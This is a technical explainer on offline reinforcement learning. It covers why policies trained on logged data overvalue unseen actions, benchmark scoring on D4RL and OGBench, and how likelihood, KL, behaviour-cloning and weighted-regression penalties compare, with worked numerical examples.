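# Offline reinforcement learning with behaviour-likelihood and Q-value objectives

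## Why can a policy not simply maximise values learned from logged data?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what follows, adjusts its rule and acts again. That loop is expensive or dangerous in many settings, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, education, healthcare and driving among them. The paper defines the offline setting as one in which the program has no contact with its environment until training has ended and the rule is put to use.

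Learning the value of each action from logged data and then picking the action with the highest learned value often fails badly. A large family of methods therefore adds to the objective a second term that favours actions resembling the recorded ones.

### The setting and its two networks

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides data for tasks such as using a robot arm to put a cube on a marked spot. To collect the data, a scripted controller repeatedly picks up a random cube and sets it down somewhere random. At each time step, the arm and cube are in a state *s*, the controller issues an action *a* (a motion command), and the environment returns a reward *r* and a next state *s′*. The log $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of such transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The controller placed cubes without regard to any marked spot, so the researchers choose a goal afterwards and label the logged transitions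 with rewards for it.

The behaviour policy, μ, is the rule that produced the log. Here it is a script; elsewhere it may be a mixture of human operators with undocumented habits. The policy being trained is π, with parameters θ. The goal is to maximise its expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

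The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and the discounted Q-value one step later. Actor-critic methods turn this equation into a regression. A network called the critic, $Q_\phi$, minimises

$$L_Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',\pi_\theta(s'))-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

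where $\bar\phi$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's own parameters. Using the critic's estimates as part of its own targets is known as bootstrapping. The policy network, or actor, minimises

$$L_\pi(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big],$$

so each gradient step moves its action towards whatever the critic rates more highly. Four of the quantities in the critic's loss come from the log. The fifth, the action $\pi_\theta(s')$, comes from the actor, and the log may contain nothing like it.

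### How one false value spreads

Suppose a robot arm can be in three situations, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for putting the cube on a target spot. In A, the gripper is above the cube, and the logged action is to grasp it, which leads to B. In B, the cube is beside the spot, and the log contains two actions. Placing the cube earns the reward and ends the episode, while lifting it leads to C. In C, the cube is high over the spot, and the logged action is to lower it, which earns the reward. The log has no example of flinging the cube from C. Flinging it would earn nothing, but the critic extrapolates from other fast movements and estimates its value at 5.

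| State and action | In the log? | True Q-value | Critic's value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, lower | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C, fling | no | 0 | 5 |
| B, place | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, lift | yes | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| A, grasp | yes | 0.9 | 4.05 |

The actor picks the fling in C. The target for lifting in B then becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the target for grasping in A becomes 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. In B the actor now chooses lifting over placing, although both actions are in the log and placing is better. On the real arm, the policy grasps, lifts, flings and receives no reward. The critic's training loss is still zero because its values match the targets for every logged transition.

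An online learner would fling the cube once, record a reward of 0, and lower its estimate, and the values in B and A would then fall too. Offline, the regression has no term for that action, so no recorded reward corrects the estimate. If the critic had guessed −5 instead, the actor would have ignored the fling and the error would have done no harm. Maximisation therefore selects the errors that are too high.

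Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the phenomenon extrapolation error. They attributed it to missing data, to estimates of the environment's dynamics based on too few transitions, and to a training loss that weights actions by how often they appear in the log instead of how often the new policy takes them. They proved that if the critic is stored as a table, a state-action pair missing from the log keeps its initial value. A neural network's estimate for such a pair depends on what the network learned from neighbouring data.

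Maximising learned values can fail even when the log contains only optimal behaviour. In a two-state example from the same paper, action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the log contains only the optimal choices: action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second. A method that generalises across states learns the right values for both logged state-action pairs, about 5.26 and 4.74 with γ = 0.9. But because the log contains action 1 only in the first state, the method also assigns it 5.26 in the second state, and chooses it there. If that estimate also entered the targets, the value of action 1 would satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q, which gives 10.

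Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the spread as a recursion. If $\zeta_k$ is the critic's total error at iteration *k* and $\delta_k$ the error newly made in that iteration's regression, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')].$$

Each backup shrinks old errors by a factor of γ and adds new ones. $\delta_k$ tends to be large on unlogged actions because training never directly reduces it there.

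### The early experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2019 conference, tested an actor-critic algorithm of the kind above, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A first DDPG agent produced the data, and a second learned from them without touching the simulator. They tried three logs:

- **Final buffer:** everything the first agent did over a million training steps, with heavy noise added to its actions for variety.
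- **Concurrent:** the two agents trained side by side on the same growing log, to which only the first contributed.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

Over five random seeds, the second agent did much worse than the first in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent case isolates the cause best, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, but only the first could see its own actions tested. A large gap still opened between them in every trial. With expert data, the second agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken.

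More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a related algorithm, on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The estimated values were enormous but the actual returns were negative, and adding more data did not close the gap. The problem also occurs when actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms performed worse than the data-collecting policy on several Atari games, where the player picks from a short list of moves.

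Whether maximising learned values fails depends on how much of the action space the log covers. Fujimoto and colleagues trained plain DDPG on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour in two very small problems, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. In larger tasks, random behaviour rarely covers enough of the action space.

### D4RL, OGBench and the normalised score

Later work mostly reports results on two collections of simulated tasks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the finished policy. Its tasks include walking robots, mazes, a dexterous hand, a kitchen robot and traffic. For the walking robots, the "medium" dataset comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" contains the whole training history up to that level, and "medium-expert" combines equal parts expert and weaker data.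 The maze data come from a controller walking between assorted points, so a good policy must join pieces of different trajectories, which is called stitching. *Minari* (2026), a public library of such datasets, now hosts 31 from D4RL.

Returns differ in scale from task to task, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

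A score of 0 is the average return of uniformly random actions, and 100 is the return of a reference expert, though a policy can score higher. The reference is a trained SAC agent for the walking robots and an estimate of the maximum possible score for the kitchen. The score measures only reward, so a policy can score well while taking actions far from those in the data. Papers also add scores over several tasks, so totals can reach several hundred.

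On halfcheetah-medium, Fu and colleagues report a score of 36.1 for behaviour cloning, which only imitates the logged data, and −4.3 for SAC trained offline with no constraint, which is worse than random motion. On halfcheetah-random, whose data come from an untrained policy, offline SAC scores 30.5 and cloning scores 2.1. These scores are averages over only three seeds, but the gaps are wide, and the reversal fits the point about coverage.

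OGBench is newer and harder. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, and in its basic tasks a policy must be able to reach any of several goals. Park and colleagues score policies by success rate, averaged over five test goals, so OGBench percentages are not normalised scores. Single-task variants fix one goal and add rewards, which suits the methods discussed here. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 of these variants as its standard set.

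### Density, log-likelihood and KL divergence

Keeping a policy near the data requires a measure of nearness. For a short list of actions the probability μ(a|s) will do. A motion command varies continuously, and any exact command has probability zero, so the measure has to be a density, a curve whose area over a range gives the probability of that range:

$$P(u\le a\le v\mid s)=\int_u^v\mu(a\mid s)\,da.$$

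A density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a height of about 4 at its centre.

The log-likelihood of an action is the logarithm of its density (or of its probability, for a short list). For a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ,

$$\log\mu(a\mid s)=-\frac{(a-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big).$$

With σ = 0.1 this is about 1.4 at the centre and −11.1 five standard deviations away. An out-of-distribution action is one that the behaviour policy would take in that state with negligible probability or density. Kumar and colleagues drew the line at a threshold ε: a support constraint forbids every action whose density under μ falls below it, and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. (A policy can also wander into states the log never visited, which is a separate problem.)

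KL divergence compares two whole distributions, by averaging the log-ratio under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\log p(a)-\log q(a)\big].$$

The KL divergence between the behaviour policy μ and the trained policy π is zero only when the two agree, and its value depends on their order. Suppose μ takes one action 99% of the time and another 1%, while π splits evenly between them. The reverse direction, KL(π‖μ), averages under π and is about 1.61, mostly because π often takes an action that μ almost never does. The forward direction, KL(μ‖π), is about 0.64.

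### Training the critic on logged actions only

One remedy removes the actor's action from the critic's targets altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, added a second network, $V_\psi(s)$, which estimates the value of a state from its better logged actions. It minimises

$$L_V(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\big],\qquad u=Q_{\bar\phi}(s,a)-V_\psi(s).$$

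This is expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares. At τ = 0.5 it yields the ordinary mean. Above 0.5, actions better than the current estimate weigh more than worse ones, and $V_\psi$ rises towards the top of the logged range. The critic then fits

$$L_Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V_\psi(s')-Q_\phi(s,a))^2\big],$$

in which no unlogged action appears. The two steps need separate networks because a single lopsided fit to the targets would also favour lucky transitions, mistaking a fortunate outcome for a good action.

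In the arm example, the calculation never uses the false value of 5. V(C) is 1, because lowering is the only logged action there. If placing and lifting are equally common in B and τ = 0.9, V(B) is 0.99, and the estimated value of grasping in A is 0.891, compared with a true value of 0.9.

As τ approaches 1, $V_\psi$ approaches the value of the best action that μ could take, and Kostrikov and colleagues prove this for exact solutions. In practice, a rare good action is hard to recover. If one logged action in ten is worth 1 and the others 0, the expectile is 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ also makes the regression harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for the ant mazes, which a four-legged robot has to navigate. In the tests reported in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high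 τ cut total return by 16.2%.

The value networks do not yet give a policy. Implicit Q-learning extracts one by weighted imitation, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp\big((Q_{\bar\phi}(s,a)-V_\psi(s))/T\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The factor log π(a|s), evaluated at a logged action, is the behaviour cloning term, and the exponential gives better actions more weight. The objective is nearly plain cloning when the temperature *T* is high, and lowering *T* concentrates the weight on the best logged actions.

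The method scored a total of 692.4 on nine D4RL walking datasets, about the same as the best earlier method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which scored 698.5. On six ant mazes, which require stitching together parts of different trajectories, it scored 378.0, compared with 303.6 for CQL and 100.2 for behaviour cloning. Park and colleagues tested a goal-reaching version on OGBench's cube tasks. It succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, compared with 6% for behaviour cloning, but its success rate was 3% with three cubes and 0% with four.

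The critic's false value for the fling remains because nothing in this training lowers it. Weighted imitation never uses that value, but an actor trained on the loss −Q(s, π(s)) would quickly learn to choose the fling. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) accordingly lists that loss as an alternative only with a behaviour cloning term added. In-sample training keeps the error out of the critic's targets, but an actor that maximises the critic directly still needs a separate constraint.

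## What objective joins behaviour likelihood to value, and which policy does it favour?

A support constraint requires the actor's actions to have a minimum density under the behaviour policy, which keeps the actor away from actions whose values the critic has only extrapolated. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wu, Wu and colleagues introduce SPOT, which uses two approximations to turn this constraint into a single expression that adds an action's log-likelihood to its value.

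### From a density floor to a penalty

A floor of ε, applied to the critic's targets as well as to the actor, changes the Bellman backup to

$$(\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a':\,\mu(a'\mid s')>\varepsilon}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

In the previous section's robot arm example, the maximum in C then includes only lowering, so the false value of 5 for the fling never reaches B or A.

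The floor can reduce value by excluding actions that are rare but good. Let α(ε) be the largest amount by which the restriction lowers any single backup of the true optimal values. Wu and colleagues, adapting an analysis by Kumar and colleagues, bound the total loss by α(ε)/(1 − γ). If α(ε) is 0.1, the total loss is at most 1 when γ = 0.9 and at most 10 when γ = 0.99. The bound applies to exact values. A lower floor reduces this loss but allows more actions whose values the critic may misestimate.

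For a policy network that outputs one action per state, the problem reads

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_s\,\log\mu(\pi_\theta(s)\mid s)>\log\varepsilon.$$

This sets one constraint per state, so a continuous state space has infinitely many constraints. SPOT therefore replaces the minimum over states with the average log-likelihood over states in the dataset, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}[\log\mu(\pi_\theta(s)\mid s)]>\log\varepsilon$, which Wu and colleagues call a heuristic approximation.

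A floor on the average log-density across states is much weaker than the original floor, which applies in every state. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a log-density of about 1.4 at the centre and −11.1 five standard deviations out. Suppose the floor is 0, and the policy takes the central action in nine states out of ten and an action five standard deviations away in the tenth. Its average log-density is about 0.13, so it meets the averaged floor even though it violates the original one in a tenth of states.

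The second approximation moves the constraint into the objective. The usual treatment multiplies the constraint by a factor λ ≥ 0 and adds it to the quantity being maximised. The constant log ε does not depend on θ and drops out, which leaves

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))+\lambda\log\hat\mu(\pi_\theta(s)\mid s)\big].$$

Here μ̂ is the behaviour model, a network fitted to the log and used in place of the unknown μ. The second part is the likelihood term, and λ is the likelihood weight.

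In a full constrained optimisation, λ would rise whenever the policy fell below the average floor and fall whenever it was above it. SPOT instead keeps λ fixed and tunes it as a setting. Some evidence supports that choice. Kumar and colleagues' method automatically adjusts its weight to keep a sample-based distance between the two policies below a limit. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) reran that method with the recommended limit and found that the weight kept rising throughout training, which implied that the policy almost never met the limit. A fixed weight did modestly but consistently better.

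With λ fixed, the objective no longer sets a minimum on an action's density under the behaviour policy. It trades value against log-likelihood, so an action with a tenth of the density of another needs a Q-value higher by 2.3λ to score equally, since log 10 is about 2.3. A large enough error in the critic can therefore outweigh any fall in density that stops short of zero. The trade-off also depends on the scale of the rewards. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every Q-value by 100, so the same λ restrains the policy a hundred times less. To limit this effect, SPOT divides Q by its average absolute value over each training batch.

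The floor admits the same actions whether it is set on the density or on its logarithm, but the choice matters a great deal in the penalty. When the density falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the raw value barely changes, but the log-density drops by 6.9, and it falls without limit as the density approaches zero.

### An earlier route to the same term

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, had already used a similar term, as the SPOT paper acknowledges. They wanted a policy that would improve on the behaviour policy, and began with an identity for the difference between two policies' expected returns:

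$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which an action beats the behaviour policy's average in that state, and $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that π spends there. The log contains states that μ visited, so Xu and colleagues reweight them by the ratio $w(s)=d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$. Their estimate of that ratio is valid only if π takes no action that μ would never take. They impose this condition through a floor on the average of log μ(a|s), turn the floor into a penalty, and arrive at

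$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[w(s)\,Q^\mu(s,a)+\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)\big].$$

The critic here estimates $Q^\mu$, the value of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy. Its training targets never use the new policy's actions, which removes one source of extrapolation error. But its estimates also leave out any improvements the new policy would make at later steps.

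Dividing by w(s) gives a likelihood weight of λ·d^μ(s)/d^π(s), which varies by state. Xu and colleagues argue that this allows more freedom in states of high confidence. However, the ratio compares how often π and μ visit a state, which indicates little about how much data the state has. A state that π visits ten times as often as μ gets a weight of λ/10, even if the log has few examples of it. Xu and colleagues also describe the objective as a lower bound on the improvement, reasoning that μ(a|s) is at most 1. That holds for probabilities, but a density can exceed 1, which makes the likelihood term positive.

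### The reverse-KL objective and its optimum

A policy may also spread its choices over several actions. The usual way to keep such a policy near the data is to subtract the reverse KL divergence from its expected value:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Writing out the divergence splits this into three parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\mu(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

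where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The first two parts are SPOT's objective, averaged over the policy's actions. The likelihood term is thus the KL penalty without the entropy, which is also how Xu and colleagues describe theirs.

The full objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}\big],$$

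where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting log μ = log π* − Q/λ + log Z into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z(s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and λ log Z(s) is the highest attainable score. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this solution.

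As the weight λ grows, the policy changes from greedy choice within the support of μ to a copy of μ. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) proves that λ log Z(s) falls steadily over the same range, from the highest Q-value among the actions μ can take to the average Q-value under μ. An action with probability zero under μ keeps probability zero at every λ, but the exponential can multiply the probability of a rare action many times over.

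### A rare action with a false value

Suppose a state offers three actions that the behaviour policy μ takes with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The critic assigns them Q-values of 1, 2 and 10. The first two are correct, but action 3 is actually worth 0, so action 2 is best. The last two rows of the table give Q + λ log μ, which SPOT's objective maximises.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
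|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Critic's value | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| KL optimum, λ = 1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.2% |
| KL optimum, λ = 5 | 62.8% | 31.8% | 5.4% |
| Q + λ log μ, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5.39 |
| Q + λ log μ, λ = 5 | −0.78 | −4.19 | −13.03 |

At λ = 1, the false value outweighs both penalties, so the KL optimum takes action 3 about 98% of the time and the entropy-free optimum always takes it. At λ = 5, the KL optimum still takes action 3 about 5% of the time, five times as often as the behaviour policy, while the entropy-free optimum takes action 1 instead.

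No value of λ makes the entropy-free objective choose action 2. It chooses action 3, which the critic misvalues, when λ is below about 2.1, and action 1 when λ is above that. If the critic had valued action 3 correctly, any λ below about 1.1 would have selected action 2, an improvement on action 1. With the critic's error, any λ large enough to rule out action 3 also makes the objective prefer action 1 to action 2.

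When the penalty is strong, the two objectives also produce policies with different true rewards. The behaviour policy earns 1.28 on average. The KL optimum at λ = 5 earns 1.26, and it approaches the behaviour policy as λ grows. The entropy-free policy at λ = 5 earns 1.00, because it always takes the most common action and misses the 29% of cases in which the behaviour policy took a better action.

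### What dropping the entropy changes

Without an entropy term, a stochastic policy's score is the average of Q + λ log μ over the actions it takes. An average can't exceed its largest value, so always taking the highest-scoring action in each state is optimal. Consistent with this, when Wu and colleagues trained SPOT with a stochastic policy and no entropy term, the policy's standard deviation quickly shrank to nearly zero.

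Chen and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a normal distribution with a fixed, extremely small spread. The distribution's entropy is the same wherever its centre lies, so dropping the entropy term doesn't change which centre is best. For a policy with a fixed spread, SPOT's objective is therefore equivalent to the reverse-KL objective.

Xu and colleagues argue on practical grounds for leaving entropy out. Randomness helps an agent discover better actions in online learning, but offline training involves no exploration, and they expect the best policy obtainable from the data to be close to deterministic. However, a deterministic policy can concentrate entirely on one overvalued action and pass its error into the critic's targets. Wu and colleagues raise this concern and respond by adding random noise to the actions in the targets. Restoring entropy also carries a risk, because a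 policy that samples widely is more likely to draw actions outside the data.

Dropping the entropy also makes the best action depend on which variable represents it. Replacing the action a with u = g(a) changes the behaviour density from μ(a) to μ(a)/|g′(a)|, because the same probability now covers a wider or narrower range. This shifts log π and log μ by the same amount, so the shifts cancel in the KL divergence, but the shift remains in the likelihood term because that term contains only log μ.

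Rescaling the action, such as from metres to centimetres, shifts every log-density by the same constant. The best action stays the same, but a log-density floor of, say, 0 now sets a different limit. A non-linear change can move the best action. Suppose the action is a speed whose logarithm has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under μ, and the critic values all speeds equally. The density is highest at a speed of 1 if the action is expressed as the logarithm, but at about 0.37 if it is expressed as the speed itself, even though the data and the values are identical. This has some practical importance because many policy networks, including those of Wu, Tucker and Nachum, pass their output through a non-linear function that confines it to a permitted range.

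### The likelihood term and the behaviour cloning term

Much of the literature keeps a policy near the data with a different logarithm. Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Flow*, give as the simplest form of the actor's loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\,\hat a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-Q_\phi(s,\hat a)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The logarithm here is the behaviour cloning term, evaluated at a logged action. The likelihood term instead evaluates the behaviour model's density at the policy's own action. Cloning is convenient because it needs no behaviour model. If the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the cloning term reduces to the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one, apart from a constant. TD3+BC, a widely used baseline, adds this squared distance to a standard actor-critic algorithm.

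Averaged over the data, −log π(a|s) equals the forward divergence KL(μ‖π) plus a constant. The forward divergence is large when π gives little probability to actions μ takes often, while the reverse divergence KL(π‖μ) is large when π often takes actions μ rarely takes. If a policy is too simple to match μ exactly, minimising the forward divergence tends to make it cover all the common actions and whatever lies between them (mode-covering). Minimising the reverse divergence tends to make it settle on one group of common actions (mode-seeking).

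A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side shows the difference. Suppose half the logged steering commands come from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, each with standard deviation 0.2. A command of 0 drives straight into the obstacle. Cloning these data with a single normal distribution matches their mean and variance, giving a policy with mean 0 and standard deviation about 1.02. The log-density of the data is about −11.8 at 0 and about 0 at −1 and +1, so the cloned policy's most likely command is one that the behaviour policy practically never gave. About 30% of the cloned policy's commands fall between −0.4 and 0.4, compared with about 0.1% of the logged ones.

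The forward divergence is about 0.94 for the wide distribution centred on 0 and about 24.3 for a narrow one that copies only the group at +1, so cloning, which minimises it, selects the wide policy. The reverse divergence is about 3.7 for the wide distribution and about 0.69 for the narrow one, so the reverse-KL penalty selects the narrow policy.

A squared-distance cloning term can still favour unlikely actions after a value function is added. Let Q(a) = a, so that larger commands are better, and let the policy be deterministic. With the likelihood term and λ = 1, the best action is 1.04, just beyond the centre of the right-hand group. With a squared-distance penalty of weight 1, the best action is 0.5, where the log-density is −3.1. Doubling the weight moves the best action to 0.25, where the log-density is −7.0. A stronger squared-distance penalty can make the policy's action less like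 any recorded action because it pulls that action towards the average of the data.

A policy that can represent several separate groups of actions avoids this averaging. In two-dimensional tests by Doo and colleagues, a policy built from a flow model (a network that transforms random noise into actions through many small steps) reproduced spiral-shaped data accurately when the cloning weight was high. Its training became unstable when they lowered the weight to give value more influence. A one-step version trained more stably but could not reproduce the shape of the data.

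Cloning has another weakness, which appears even when the policy can take any form. For a list of discrete actions, the best policy under Q plus the cloning term is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda\,\mu(a\mid s)}{\nu-Q(s,a)},$$

where the number ν, at least as large as the highest Q-value, makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-action example at λ = 5, this formula gives the overvalued action 44%, compared with 5% for the reverse-KL optimum. If μ never takes the third action and takes the second 30% of the time, the cloning optimum still gives the third about 42%. The forward divergence charges a policy for neglecting logged actions, and charges nothing extra for choosing unlogged ones. With continuous actions and a squared-distance penalty, distance from the data does restrain the policy, but the restraint comes from the policy's restricted form.

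### Weighted regression

The weighted imitation of implicit Q-learning, described in the previous section, combines the reverse-KL optimum with a forward divergence. Chen and colleagues show that minimising KL(π*‖π), where π* is the optimum derived above, amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The behaviour policy's density no longer appears because the logged actions are already sampled from that policy. Minimising KL(π‖π*) instead gives back the reverse-KL objective. Both methods therefore target π* and differ only in how they approximate it when π cannot match it.

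In the steering example, suppose the critic assigns a value of 1 to every command in the right-hand group and 0 to every command in the left-hand group. At λ = 1, weighted regression gives the right-hand group 73% of the weight, and a single normal distribution centres on 0.46, where the log-density is −3.6. Lowering λ to 0.2 gives that group over 99% of the weight and moves the centre to 0.99. A low λ therefore removes most of the averaging when one group is clearly better, but no λ does so when both groups are equally good.

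Chen and colleagues illustrate the same difference with single-decision problems, in which a normal distribution fitted by weighted regression lands between groups of good actions. They recommend either a more expressive policy or the reverse KL direction. One advantage of weighted regression is that it uses the critic's values only at logged actions. The reverse-KL objective and SPOT's objective evaluate the critic at whatever actions the policy chooses, and depend on the likelihood penalty to outweigh the critic's errors at those actions.

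The table sets the four forms side by side. The last column gives the solution when the policy can take any form.

| Form | What the policy maximises in state *s* | Where it evaluates the log-density | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | $Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\log\hat\mu(\pi(s)\mid s)$ | the policy's action | the single action with the highest $Q+\lambda\log\hat\mu$ |
| Reverse KL | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q+\lambda\log\hat\mu]+\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ | the policy's actions | $\hat\mu\,e^{Q/\lambda}/Z$ |
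| Behaviour cloning term | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[\log\pi]$ | logged actions | $\lambda\mu/(\nu-Q)$ |
| Weighted regression | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[e^{Q/\lambda}\log\pi]/Z$ | logged actions | $\mu\,e^{Q/\lambda}/Z$ |

### A penalty still acts inside the support

Under a support constraint, the policy chooses by value alone among actions whose behaviour likelihood meets a minimum. Each of the penalties above still favours common actions over uncommon ones, even when the data cover both well.

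*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with squared-distance cloning, the trained policy falls short of the optimum at any finite weight on Q if the logged actions are not optimal. At the optimal action, the slope of Q is zero but the slope of the cloning term is not, so moving away from that action can still raise the combined objective. The paper tests the result on a problem with one decision and two-dimensional actions. The best action is (0, 0), the value falls with the square of the distance from it, and the logged actions centre on (2, 2). Policies trained with squared-distance, KL and likelihood-based cloning all ended between the two points.

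The same reasoning applies to the likelihood term whenever the slope of log μ̂ at the best action is not zero. If the logged actions in this problem have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the objective with λ = 1 selects about (0.67, 0.67). A moderately low density floor would permit the best action, which is two standard deviations from the centre in each coordinate. SPOT's derivation begins with a support constraint, but its final objective also favours actions with higher density.

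Kumar and colleagues argued that keeping a policy within the support of the data is better than making it resemble the data, but it is less clear how much this distinction matters in practice. Wu, Tucker and Nachum compared four measures of divergence on simulated robots and found none consistently better. They also briefly tried two measures designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. They suggest that noise in the behaviour policy mainly increased the variety of states, and that actions within any one state varied little. If so, their tests could hardly distinguish the two approaches, and they expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states.

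### Penalising the actor alone, or the critic's targets too

The same study supplies a common framework for these methods, behaviour regularised actor-critic (BRAC), which has two main versions. In policy regularisation, the penalty enters only the actor's objective. In the value penalty version, it also enters the critic's targets:

$$r+\gamma\big(Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')-\lambda\,D(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\mu(\cdot\mid s'))\big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

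where D is the chosen divergence. The critic then learns the discounted sum of rewards minus all future penalties. An action that leads to a state in which the policy will depart from the data becomes less attractive in advance.

The robot arm example shows the effect of the extra penalty. Suppose the behaviour model gives the fling in C a probability of 0.001, and λ = 0.5. The divergence for a policy that always flings is −log 0.001, or about 6.9, so the penalty is about 3.45. The fling still scores 1.55, more than the 1 for lowering, so the actor chooses it in both versions. With policy regularisation, the targets don't include the penalty, and the false value spreads as before, giving 4.5 for lifting in B and 4.05 for grasping in A. With the value penalty, the target for lifting is about 1.39. The two logged actions in B are equally common, so choosing either one adds a penalty of 0.35,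 and the target for grasping is about 0.94. That is close to 0.9, the value of grasping when the arm then places the cube directly for a reward of 1.

The penalties also accumulate when the policy chooses good actions. If the logged data contain two equally common actions in every state and the policy always takes the better one, the penalty is λ log 2 per step, or about 0.69 at λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties lower the critic's value by about 69. *FOCAL* (2020), which trains one policy for a family of related tasks, reports a more severe case. On complex tasks such as controlling a simulated four-legged robot, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight before training converged, and the critic's values became hugely negative and its gradients exploded. With policy regularisation, the learned values stayed near the real ones.

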